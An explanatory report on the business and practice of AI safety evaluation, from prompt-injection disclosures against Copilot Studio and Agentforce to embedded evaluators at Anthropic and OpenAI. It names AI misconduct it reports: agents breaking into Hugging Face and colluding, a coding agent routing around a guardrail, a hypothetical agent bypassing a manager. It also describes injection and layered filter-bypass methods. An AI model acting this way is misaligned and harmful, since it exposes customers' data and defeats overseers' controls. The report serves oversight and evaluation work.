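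Trent AI has a looser connection with a university. One of its three founders, Neil Lawrence, is a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, but he was previously a director at Amazon, and the other two came from companies such as Spotify and Amazon's cloud business. In its launch announcement, Trent AI doesn't trace the product to any particular academic discovery. Cambridge seems to have contributed mostly expertise and reputation. It may also have provided an early user, since the product's listed early users include ML@Cam, apparently a Cambridge research group. Customers can read the papers behind Gray Swan's products, but they would have to judge Trent AI largely by its founders' careers.

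### What they study

Much of the research consists of new tests. Gray Swan's injection competition is a recent example from a company. Non-profits do similar work on a smaller scale. In July 2025 FAR.AI published a test of how willing models are to argue for harmful beliefs or illegal acts, and found that models often did so when simply asked. It tested newer models in February 2026, which showed that developers were moving in opposite directions. According to FAR.AI's *Red-Teaming & Evaluation* page, models from OpenAI and Anthropic by then almost never complied on extreme topics such as radicalisation, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request.

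Researchers often study defences by trying to break them. FAR.AI attacked models surrounded by several layers of filters, using scenarios that could lead to a catastrophe. Conventional attacks never succeeded, but FAR.AI's STACK method, which gets past the layers one at a time, succeeded in 71 per cent of cases. A company that tested such a system only with conventional attacks could truthfully have advertised an attack success rate of zero. The result is consistent with what happened to Perplexity's guard once attackers could keep trying.

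Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, has produced fewer products. Of the services on Gray Swan's list, only the training for open-weight models changes the model itself. In one 2024 example of interpretability research, FAR.AI took an OpenAI model that turns text into long lists of numbers and reduced each list to a single number. That number alone was enough to answer 73.7 per cent of the questions in a test about human wellbeing correctly, compared with 74.6 per cent for a different model specially trained for the test. So the first model already represented something close to wellbeing, although nobody had trained it to. This result falls far short of a tool that could warn the manufacturer that its purchasing agent has acquired an unwanted goal.

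Other studies, including Apollo's work on scheming and Gray Swan's public test of cheating, look for deceptive or unauthorised behaviour. FAR.AI built a version of the party game Among Us, in which some players must lie to the others to win. Most benchmarks stop being useful once models reach the top score, but a game against other models gets harder as the opponents improve. However, the rules reward lying, so success in the game shows that a model can deceive, but not that it would do so in ordinary work such as paying invoices.

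### Finding flaws in other companies' agents

Security companies also look for flaws in products that customers already use, and publish what they find. When Capsule Security, which makes Guardian Agents and ClawGuard, announced its launch and $7 million funding round on 15 April 2026, it also announced flaws it had found in two agent platforms, Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Salesforce's Agentforce.

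Capsule called the Microsoft flaw ShareLeak. VentureBeat's *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway* (2026) describes how it worked. An attacker filled in a public form on SharePoint, Microsoft's system for sharing documents and data, and wrote text in the comments field that imitated a system message. Copilot Studio joined this text directly to the agent's instructions. The agent then looked up customer data and emailed it to the attacker. Microsoft's safety mechanisms flagged the request as suspicious, but the email went out anyway. A separate tool for preventing data leaks wasn't triggered, because the agent was allowed to use Outlook in this way.

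Microsoft's notice confirms the main points. It appears in MITRE's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), an entry in the public catalogue that assigns CVE numbers to known software flaws. Microsoft scored the flaw 7.5 out of 10 for severity, which counts as "high". Capsule's launch publicity called it critical, and STAR Labs' *Copilot Studio* (2026), a listing of the same notice, shows that Microsoft also applied its own label "Critical". The listing credits Capsule with the discovery and records no known attacks on real customers.

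The notice's omissions matter more to customers. Its one-sentence description mentions neither SharePoint nor prompt injection, so a company that read it in January could not have known which of its agents had been at risk. Capsule found the flaw on 24 November 2025 and Microsoft fixed it on 15 January, but Capsule did not publish the details until 90 days after the fix. Researchers often withhold details to give customers time to install a fix, but here customers had nothing to install because Microsoft runs Copilot Studio on its own servers. Capsule may have been waiting for Salesforce, but the timing also suited its launch. In April, VentureBeat advised companies to search their records from 24 November to 15 January for signs of theft. That period is probably too short, since the flaw presumably existed before Capsule found it.

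VentureBeat's article reports that the data got out during Capsule's tests despite the warning from Microsoft's safety mechanisms, but it describes no test of the patched product. Claw Times, a news site, then exaggerated the story by writing that Microsoft's patch had not fully stopped the leak.

Salesforce disputed more of what Capsule said. In the flaw that Capsule called PipeLeak, an attacker filled in a sales enquiry form, and the agent emailed out customer records when an employee later asked it to look at the enquiry. Capsule found no limit on how many records the agent would send. According to CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026), Salesforce accepted that the injection worked but called the leak "configuration-specific", because customers could have required a person to approve the agent's actions. Capsule replied that an agent whose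 every step needs approval isn't really an agent, and that the default settings were unsafe. When Capsule published its findings, Salesforce had not given the flaw a CVE number or issued a public notice. According to Claw Times, Salesforce later said it had fixed the specific scenario and made human confirmation the default for emails that agents send. Changing the default looks like a concession to Capsule.

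Company research can also serve as advertising, so readers may doubt whether to trust it. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) expresses an instinctive suspicion of such reports because so many are overhyped, but it found one from the security company Zenity sobering. Zenity had built a copy of an agent that the consultancy McKinsey made with Copilot Studio, and one email was enough to make the copy send customer data to an attacker.

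The best reason to believe Capsule is that its rivals keep finding much the same thing. Three companies have now taken data from Salesforce agents through the same kind of sales form, which Salesforce Ben describes in its account of the first case:

| Name of flaw | Found by | Published | How the data got out | Salesforce's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForcedLeak | Noma | September 2025 | Web addresses | Allowed only trusted addresses |
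| PipeLeak | Capsule | April 2026 | Emails sent by the agent | Made human confirmation the default |
| SalesBleed | Zenity | September 2026 | Address lookups that got around the trusted list | Closed the gap in August |

Each response blocked one way to get data out, but outsiders could still get instructions in through the form. Zenity reported SalesBleed in June and published only after the August fix, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*. Microsoft has had similar problems with its 365 Copilot assistant. In December 2026, the researchers who had found a flaw called EchoLeak in 2025 reported three more ways to steal data. They had used AI agents to write and test the hostile emails. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) reports that Microsoft had fixed all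 three by mid-November, but that the public records for two were still empty.

These reports prove that an attack can work, but not how often it does or how many customers it has harmed. They can still help a buyer make an agent safer. Capsule's chief executive, Naor Paz, says an agent is exploitable if it can see private data, read material from outsiders and send messages out. The manufacturer's purchasing agent does all three. The manufacturer could make it much safer, without buying anything from Capsule, by letting it write only to addresses already on file.

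### What each side needs from the other

Companies have records of real attacks, engineers to maintain software, customers whose systems they can observe, and sometimes access to unreleased models. A university could not easily have run 1.8 million attacks on agents, including agents built on unreleased models. Security companies also have a reason to keep testing Salesforce's forms after the first paper on them appears, when a journal might consider the question settled.

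Universities contribute open methods, students with several years to spend on a problem, and researchers who are free to conclude that a product doesn't work. They can also check other people's results, though academics advance their careers more by publishing new findings than by repeating old studies. Companies get trained people and ideas that they didn't have to pay for, as Gray Swan did with circuit breakers. In return, universities can get data, money and problems from practice, but on terms the company sets.

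Universities are also expected to study things that nobody will buy. Carnegie Mellon's framework for third-party assurance is a good test of whether they do, because some of its potential users doubted that companies would want it.

### The Carnegie Mellon framework

Kim and colleagues designed a procedure meant to let an outside assessor evaluate almost any AI system. The assessor first identifies the people in six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, users, and people affected by the system. A table shows which roles should answer for each stage of the work, from deciding whether to build the system to monitoring it in use. The assessor interviews these people and collects data, code and documents. The assessor then grades both the organisation's process and the result for each part of the work, on a scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading".

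The final report gives one of four overall ratings. The lowest means the assessor didn't get enough access to judge. The others are failing to meet basic expectations, meeting them without evidence of best practice, and meeting best practice. A separate rating for poor access is sensible because it stops a company from getting a vaguely positive report by withholding its records.

Two of the researchers tried the framework on the document-tagging tool and the housing tool. They interviewed four employees about the first and seven people about the second, for one to two hours each. They found that the private firm had started its tool largely because managers wanted to show that they were doing something with AI, despite little evidence that it would work. A designer said they had built something that no one was asking for. In the housing project, a user said there was no way to learn how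 the model affected people further down the line. Kim and colleagues conclude that assurance may be most valuable before anyone builds anything, when a bad idea is easy to abandon.

These trials tested only half of the framework. The researchers didn't collect model results, data or documentation from either organisation, so they could examine how people had worked but not how well the systems performed. The firm had already retired the tagging tool. The researchers also used the first trial to design the grading scale, so that trial can't count as an independent test of it. Nobody has checked whether two assessors would give the same system the same grade, or whether organisations improve after an assessment. Kim and colleagues say a proper test of effectiveness would take a randomised study over several years.

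Kim and colleagues also gave six experts from finance, the car industry and a non-profit a ten-minute presentation on the framework and asked for their views. Most thought it sound and easy to learn. One found it less suitable for general-purpose AI, and three experts suggested changes for companies that build on somebody else's model, as the manufacturer does. A lawyer at a car company could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance, saying that internal teams know the business better. Kim and colleagues accept that companies now have little incentive to take part, and worry that some would do so just for show.

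So the university did develop a framework that had no market demand, but with help from a company that had a financial interest in it. The accounting firm PwC sponsors the Carnegie Mellon centre that funded the research, along with NIST. PwC could plausibly earn money from AI assurance if it became common. That doesn't make the framework worse, and it suggests that companies may fund research that has no customers today because they hope to have some later.

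### What stays private

Gray Swan advertises its benchmarks as proprietary. Secrecy keeps developers from training on the questions, but it also prevents readers from checking for unfair scenarios or mistakes by the judges. Dziemian and colleagues published enough detail about the injection competition for an outsider to work out that the rule about concealment roughly doubled the gap between the best and worst models. Outsiders could not have learned this from a ranking alone.

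The million attack records are a harder case. Publishing an attack that still works is dangerous, because many successful attacks work again on the same model. Publishing becomes less dangerous once developers have trained their models to resist the attack, but the company still has a commercial reason to withhold it, because it remains useful for training Shade and Cygnal and a rival could use it too. A company that never releases any of its old attacks is probably protecting its business more than the public.

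Findings about a client's system usually belong to the client, so a developer can study the attacks on its own model and train against them, but an academic who wants to check the published success rate can't see those attacks.

Capsule has also withheld some findings. VentureBeat reports that Capsule found flaws in coding agents whose makers it refuses to name, including one that lets hostile instructions stay in an agent's memory from one session to the next. Naming the makers could help attackers if the flaws haven't been fixed. But without the names, customers don't know whether they are affected, and other researchers can't check the claim.

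Companies keep their methods private too. Most of the experts Kim and colleagues interviewed knew of similar assessment procedures only inside companies. One mentioned McKinsey, but the researchers could find nothing public about its process. Universities also withhold information, usually for other reasons. Kim and colleagues left out details about the two organisations and removed the identifiers from some quotations to protect the people they interviewed.

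Outsiders can still check some things when companies keep their data secret. Noma, Capsule and Zenity could find weaknesses in Agentforce without each other's data, because Salesforce sells it and anyone can set up a copy. Checking a private benchmark or an unreleased model requires its owner to give someone else access. In the 2025 challenge, for example, staff of the British institute reviewed disputed results by hand, which checked some of the judging without making the attacks public. Another option is to replace test questions regularly and publish the old ones. Outsiders could then check past scores, but someone would have to keep writing new questions.

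### Does the market neglect loss of control?

Some people argue that customers pay for research on data leaks and hostile instructions, but not on the risk of people losing control of advanced AI systems. A good deal of evidence supports this. At least four security companies, Noma, Capsule, Zenity and Cato, have recently looked for leaks in the agents of just two suppliers. A leak harms a particular victim, who can buy protection, and a security company can demonstrate one with a single email. Loss of control can't be demonstrated in a sales meeting, and because it would harm everyone, including people who bought nothing, no single customer has much reason to pay to prevent it.

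The strongest counterevidence is the growing demand for Apollo's evaluations of scheming and related risks. Frontier developers pay for such work, but there are only a few of them, and Apollo still needs philanthropy for some of its research. FAR.AI, which caps its income from developers, depends much less on what they want to buy.

Donor funding doesn't guarantee that researchers will choose the neglected questions, however. FAR.AI's list of red-teaming and evaluation research has eight entries from February 2025 to February 2026. Seven are about harmful requests, persuasion or ways around safeguards, and only the Among Us study is about deception by the model itself. The five older entries include work on comparing the goals that trainers give to AI systems, on models' moral beliefs, and on tasks where larger models do worse. The list is short and covers one part of one organisation, and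 red teaming tends to focus on attacks. Still, it suggests that researchers move towards problems that are easy to demonstrate even without pressure from customers.

Work on preventing leaks may also help with controlling agents. A payment limit that stops a forged invoice also restricts an agent that has started paying suppliers early on its own initiative. When a guardrail blocked one of Capsule's unnamed coding agents from certain files, the agent found another way to the same data. A customer would call that a security problem, but it is also a small example of an agent getting around the limits people set for it. Companies that sell leak protection will probably collect many more such cases because they monitor so many agents.

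This overlap has limits. An agent that takes a forbidden route in plain view leaves a record that an ordinary monitor can catch. But much of the concern about loss of control involves more capable systems that behave well while being watched, and a product that learns from visible incidents won't collect examples of those. To study such systems, outsiders would need deep access to developers' models, and somebody would have to pay for years of work that may never become a product. At present, that money would come mostly from donors, governments and the developers themselves.

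## How much can outside evaluators see before a release?

Outside evaluators can test an unreleased frontier model only if its developer gives them access. The developer therefore has a say in almost everything that follows, from the choice of tester to the wording of the report. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the balance of power as lopsided, with no uniform rules for either side.

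### From contract to published finding

Brundage and colleagues, who surveyed current practice in January 2026, found that most outside assessments rely on public information and publicly available products rather than access to unreleased models. Public material rarely shows exactly how a developer ran its own tests or whether it softened or withheld bad results. Developers that share more typically do so under individually negotiated contracts, and the terms are seldom public.

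Those terms vary, but a pre-release engagement usually passes through six stages, and the developer has some control at each.

1. Scope. The developer decides whether to invite anyone, chooses the evaluator and negotiates the questions. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines third-party assessments as ones that confirm, or add evidence to, claims about critical capabilities and safeguards. A problem about which the developer has made no claim can easily fall outside that definition.
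2. Contract. The two sides settle confidentiality, publication rights and who pays.
3. Access. The developer supplies a snapshot, which is a saved version of the model. It decides whether the snapshot comes with tools and safety filters, and how many queries the evaluator may send.
4. Testing. The planned release sets the deadline. Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.
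5. Review. The developer reads a draft, points out errors and asks the evaluator to remove confidential details. It may also want time for repairs. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's seven principles for assessors include time to fix findings before publication.
6. Release. The developer alone decides whether to release the model. The findings may appear in its system card, in the evaluator's own report, or nowhere.

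Some of the developer's control is hard to object to, such as delaying publication of an attack that still works. Control over scope is more troubling because readers can't tell when the developer has kept a question out of the contract, whereas a redaction can leave a visible gap.

### What each kind of access can show

Charnock and colleagues distinguish three types of access to a model. With black-box access, evaluators send requests and read the output, sometimes including the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word. White-box access covers all the internals and lets evaluators train the model further. Evaluators may also receive documents and logs or interview staff, so they can learn about the company as well as the model.

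Suppose evaluators want to know whether a new model would bypass a manager whose approvals slow it down, as the manufacturer's purchasing agent did. The table gives one conclusion that each kind of access would support and one that it wouldn't. The numbers are invented.

| Access | Supports | Doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| Querying the model | It got around the manager in 12 of 400 trials | It would never do so in conditions nobody tried |
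| Reading its reasoning | In those 12 trials it wrote that the manager was too slow, so it hadn't just misread the rule | It had no such aim in the other 388, since it may not write everything down |
| Partial internals | In this situation it has one chance in 10,000 of taking the forbidden step | Its training caused the tendency |
| Full weights | A little further training is enough to make the behaviour common | The developer's staff keep the model under proper control |
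| Documents | The developer's safety argument follows from the evidence it cites | Staff do what the documents describe |
| Logs | An agent inside the company evaded an approval last month | Nothing happened that the logs missed |
| Staff interviews | Engineers know of a problem that no document mentions | The problem is as small as they think |

Safety filters limit what evaluators can learn even from simple querying. An evaluator who gets only refusals learns that the filter works on those requests, but not what the model could do if someone got past it. Evaluators therefore ask for a "helpful-only" version of the model, with its refusals removed. Reading the model's chain of thought can also help them tell whether it is unable to do something or is holding back.

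Partial access to a model's internals is most useful for studying rare behaviour. If the model has a one in 10,000 chance of taking a forbidden step in each trial, there is a 96 per cent chance that 400 trials will never show it. Evaluators who can read the model's probabilities may be able to estimate the risk without waiting for the model to take that step, but only in the situations they test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure results mean much outside the test settings.

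METR's work with Anthropic is an example of access to documents. In early 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models, including the risk from automating AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on a version of the report that included five passages missing from the public one, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR could therefore judge whether Anthropic's argument was coherent and whether the unpublished passages changed it. However, Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) points out that documents describe how a company designed its safeguards, which may work differently in practice.

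Time also limits what evaluators can do. Charnock and colleagues found that evaluation periods ranged from less than a week to more than 20 working days. Evaluators with only a few days mostly run tests they already have, while those with a month can also build new tests for the model, fix any that break, and rerun tests that gave surprising results.

Charnock and colleagues define three access levels by how much model access and information evaluators get. AL1 is black-box access with minimal information, which they think might be enough for a minor update. AL2 adds partial access to internals and substantial information, and suits larger jumps in capability. AL3 gives full access to internals and comprehensive information, for cases such as a release that depends on the result. They argue from earlier research and published evaluation reports that evaluators with deeper access miss fewer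 dangerous capabilities. That seems likely, but the paper doesn't compare what different teams find in the same model at different levels, so it doesn't show how much a developer gains by moving from AL1 to AL2.

### AI Assurance Levels

Access levels describe what evaluators can see of one model, while the four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) proposed by Brundage and colleagues grade how much confidence an audit of a whole company can give. AALs don't grade the company's safety, so an audit at a high AAL could conclude with great confidence that a developer's safeguards are poor.

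AAL-1 matches the best current practice. Auditors at this level still depend heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions mainly cover a particular system. At AAL-2, they see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements, and examine risks across the organisation, including how it uses its models internally and makes safety decisions. Auditors at higher levels assume even less, and at AAL-4 they could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

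Brundage and colleagues want AAL-1 to be the baseline for all frontier AI, and think the leading developers should aim to reach AAL-2 soon. Even AAL-1 would be a considerable change, since most assessments now use only public material. They think AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, technically or organisationally, and want developers, governments and donors to pay for research and trials. AAL-4 is especially hard because auditors can check every log they receive, but to rule out deception they also need a way to establish that no undisclosed logs, models or training runs exist.

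The paper has more than 40 authors, including staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would all probably get work if developers followed its advice. It says that authorship doesn't mean agreement with every claim. Many of the authors also know from experience what developers refuse to share, which makes their description of current practice more credible than an outsider's.

### The AEF-1 standard

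In 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that helped write the standard, has explained how it meets each of the five clauses.

The first clause covers sufficient access and resources. SecureBio tests snapshots as close as possible to what customers will use, with the same tools, reasoning settings and safeguards. It also asks for versions without safety filters or safety training, to learn what the model could do if someone bypassed these protections. In its reports, SecureBio lists the versions it received and discloses when its access was too limited to judge something relevant.

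The second clause requires evaluators to minimise conflicts of interest. SecureBio accepts money to cover the cost of some assessments but not others, and discloses which ones it was paid for. It never accepts funding that depends on the results, and doesn't let developers control its research. Whether such rules are enough is part of the larger question of who pays evaluators.

SecureBio chooses its own methods and controls the analysis and writing of its public reports. Developers see each report before publication and can identify confidential business information.

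The fourth clause requires transparent methods and results. Readers should learn which tests SecureBio ran, which tools and settings it used, what the results were, how long it had access, and whether any shortage affected its judgment. In future, SecureBio will also state which tests it keeps private and which it shares.

Under the last clause, SecureBio withholds protected intellectual property and details that could help someone cause biological harm. Developers may not use this clause to hide poor performance, and SecureBio says whether its redactions materially affect the conclusions.

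SecureBio keeps a set of tasks that it shares with nobody, and compares each model's score on them with its score on the other tasks. A large gap would suggest that the model had seen the other tasks in training. Developers receive only summary statistics, so they can't work out which tasks to train on. When results are suitable for the public, SecureBio publishes its own report alongside the developer's.

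AEF-1 binds evaluators, but a developer that hasn't agreed to it can still refuse an evaluator's request. The evaluator can then only decline the work or tell readers what it didn't get. Declining could hurt its chances of being invited again, so evaluators probably choose disclosure more often. Disclosure helps careful readers, but it can't replace a test the evaluator couldn't run.

### Three engagements compared

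*Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how government institutes tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on its user's behalf. SecureBio's most recent example of a pre-release assessment is from 2026 and covers OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a third engagement, which followed an incident rather than a planned release. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two of the investigators work for METR and the third works for Redwood Research.

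| Evaluator | What it saw | How long it had | What the public got |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | ChatGPT Agent before release, then the released product | Work in July 2025 | OpenAI's account, after it had fixed the flaws |
| UK AI Security Institute | Prototype safeguards, helpful-only models, internal policies, the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitors | May to August 2025 | The same account |
| SecureBio | By its own rules, a near-final snapshot and any unfiltered version it could obtain | A period that its rules require it to disclose | Its own assessment, without hazardous or confidential details |
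| Wijk and colleagues | About 1.2 million message-board entries, about 1,300 transcripts, and nine OpenAI researchers | Six days on site | Their own report, from which OpenAI could redact non-public information |

CAISI, the American institute, found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. At first the team thought neither was useful to an attacker. It then combined them with hostile instructions to the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. In some circumstances, an attacker could have taken over the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where the user was logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one working day. Early access helped CAISI understand the system, but the team did its red teaming on the released product, so customers may have been exposed for a time. A developer that gives an evaluator only a few days before release would be unlikely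 to get such a result in time to act on it.

The British institute could switch off parts of the safeguards and work without risking an account ban. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, and the two teams met about once a week. By the end, the institute needed sophisticated techniques to find an attack that evaded all the safeguards, and developing such an attack set off many warnings. OpenAI says the institute thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger. This is quite good evidence of improvement, but it comes from the company that made the product, whose account doesn't say what either institute was free to publish.

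SecureBio has more control over what readers learn. It published its report on an earlier model, GPT-5.5, independently of OpenAI. Its statement of principles doesn't give the length or results of the GPT-5.6 Sol assessment, so readers can't tell from it how well the rules worked in that case.

Wijk and colleagues saw the most detailed records but faced the tightest limits on their questions. OpenAI set the dates they could investigate and agreed to seven questions, one of which it had added. They could ask what the agents did, what reasoning the agents wrote down, and whether the agents concealed their actions. They could not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, or what the company planned to change.

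OpenAI originally planned two days on site, then invited the investigators back twice, and they say each return considerably deepened their understanding. On the first two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a set can show how the attack unfolded, but not how many agents saw the message board and stayed out of it. For the third visit, OpenAI searched for all agents that had used the board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, which overlapped with the first set. The investigators then took 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to its author. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts had produced well over 95 per cent of the board's relevant activity. They depended on OpenAI for the data, but could partly check whether it had left anything out.

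In August the investigators couldn't run the model behind about 95 per cent of the agents involved, and OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't either. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that, a month earlier, METR had listed what a thorough investigation would need, including running the models, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data. The investigators got nearly complete transcripts and conversations with staff, but couldn't search the main model's training data.

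The volume of records created another weakness. Three people couldn't read 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, in six days, so they used agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol to do most of the reading. The same model accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues caught their AI assistants making errors, and say they can't rule out that the assistants misled them on purpose. The researchers think a human researcher with enough time would have made fewer mistakes.

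OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general terms of the engagement, but the investigators could state whether it had removed anything important without an agreed description of it. They say it hadn't, except where the report notes otherwise. One such note covers details of how OpenAI had trained and used the main model. The investigators also made some edits to emphasis and tone after OpenAI's feedback.

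OpenAI never intended to release that research model, so no pre-release evaluation would have covered it, no matter how much access evaluators had. METR had published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, about two weeks before agents running on Sol joined the attack. Testing tied to product launches therefore misses part of the risk, because developers run powerful agents internally long before release and sometimes use models they never release.

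### Why developers limit access

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, says that effective assessments should give outsiders "only the minimum information necessary". One reason is that a rival could profit from a developer's training data or from the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Another is security, since a description of how a safeguard works can help someone defeat it, and an unfiltered model could do harm if an evaluator misused it or let it escape.

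The Forum also says that repeating a developer's tests takes a lot of computing and staff time, and that few organisations can assess frontier models securely. The quality of their methods varies, and without technical standards their results are hard to compare. The Forum adds that developers' own teams know the systems far better. The report describes the practices of the Forum's members, so it is a good guide to their reasons, but it provides little evidence that these reasons justify the limits they set.

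Charnock and colleagues answer the security argument with methods from other industries. Evaluators can study a model's internals through an interface that withholds the weights. They can read documents in a guarded room on the developer's premises, using temporary accounts that record every file they open. Non-disclosure agreements add legal penalties for leaks. Evaluators also take their own precautions. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public information to material that only a separate group within METR may see.

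In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Incidents like this are a reason to have evaluators work on the developer's premises, so that the most valuable data stays there.

The time and expense are easier to deal with. Standard terms would save both sides weeks of negotiation, and a liaison officer could spare the developer's researchers many interruptions. The Hugging Face investigation used about $400,000 of computing in six days, and OpenAI supplied it free. A small non-profit might struggle to find that sum, but it would be a minor expense for a frontier developer. Limited access partly causes the shortage of evaluators, because people learn to assess frontier models mostly by doing it.

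None of these answers fully resolves the hardest case, in which the information a company wants to keep secret is also the evidence evaluators need. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters, in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, that disputes and redactions arise because information companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. In the Hugging Face report, for example, one researcher noted that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why so many took orders from one another. Checking this explanation would require studying the training, which was confidential and outside the investigation's scope.

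Brundage and colleagues suggest showing confidential material to a few members of an audit team, on site and under a strict agreement, and publishing only the conclusion. This allows independent review while keeping the material secret. But readers must then trust the auditor's judgment without seeing the evidence, so they need good reason to believe the auditor is independent.

### What followed the September pledges

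On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place outside evaluators inside the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same, with "employee-like access". At the end of the month both companies joined Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI in signing a voluntary White House document that commits them to working with an independent external auditor or evaluator. The document doesn't settle what such an evaluator may see.

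Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic first named the consultancy Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had desks at its offices, company hardware, and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic encourages staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks.

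The METR team can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic fears that evaluators who also work for other companies could leak its designs, but says it will generally try to share architectural details when the stakes justify it. METR has separated the team from its other staff, including those who work with Anthropic on different projects. Anthropic can't veto findings about risks, incidents or its own practices, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may publicly object to a redaction without revealing what Anthropic removed.

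These terms come close to the promise and are better than observers had reason to expect. Reuters had reported earlier the same week that both companies wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish. The arrangement also looks closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1 because it includes access to staff and internal systems, though the announcement gives no grade.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access and publication rights for outside evaluators, and METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier get less access than METR, but can also publish without approval, subject to redactions they may dispute. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish anything. SecureBio is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. The approval requirement fits poorly with SecureBio's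 policy of publishing its own assessments, although that policy covers assessments of models, not documents. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review.

Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. A bank can't send its examiners away, whereas Anthropic chose to invite METR.

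OpenAI announced its programme a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations and gave each a separate task.

- Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. It will assess whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. It can set its own priorities within that run.
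- Transluce, a research lab, has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests.
- Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, will study the inside of models during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for its work, though Goodfire will also publish some of it.

OpenAI gives assessors some of the resources its researchers use, including source code, training data and saved versions of models, but assessors still have far less access than employees. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).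 If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which would give an employee who knows of a problem good reason not to report it.

The publication rules add to this. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If an engineer said that a safety monitor had been switched off for a week, for example, Apollo would need logs that proved it or confirmation from OpenAI. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could say so and explain how that limited its conclusions. OpenAI can't demand redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable, but it can remove confidential evidence that supports the finding. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which is a serious gap after an incident that mainly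 involved such a model.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI often approves individual members of the assessors' teams. Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI, as the article discloses, but OpenAI's own announcement supports some of the criticism. In a footnote, OpenAI concedes that METR's task is narrower than the broad survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed in October.

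Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also say the company has retreated from Altman's pledge. OpenAI ostensibly dismissed them for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration on safety, so they have a grievance, but they also have first-hand knowledge from working closely on the METR investigation. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls watching outside auditors bargain with OpenAI for small improvements in access and asking colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise. thezvi quotes Balesni in the blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but still welcomes the programme for its credible assessors and worthwhile questions, while noting that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

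OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. OpenAI also plans a second engagement with Transluce in early 2027. It would last about eight weeks and give Transluce deeper access to OpenAI's alignment tests and information on how they influence release decisions. Apollo has promised two reports, which will list the questions it couldn't assess. If its four months began with the announcement in November, they will end in March 2027.

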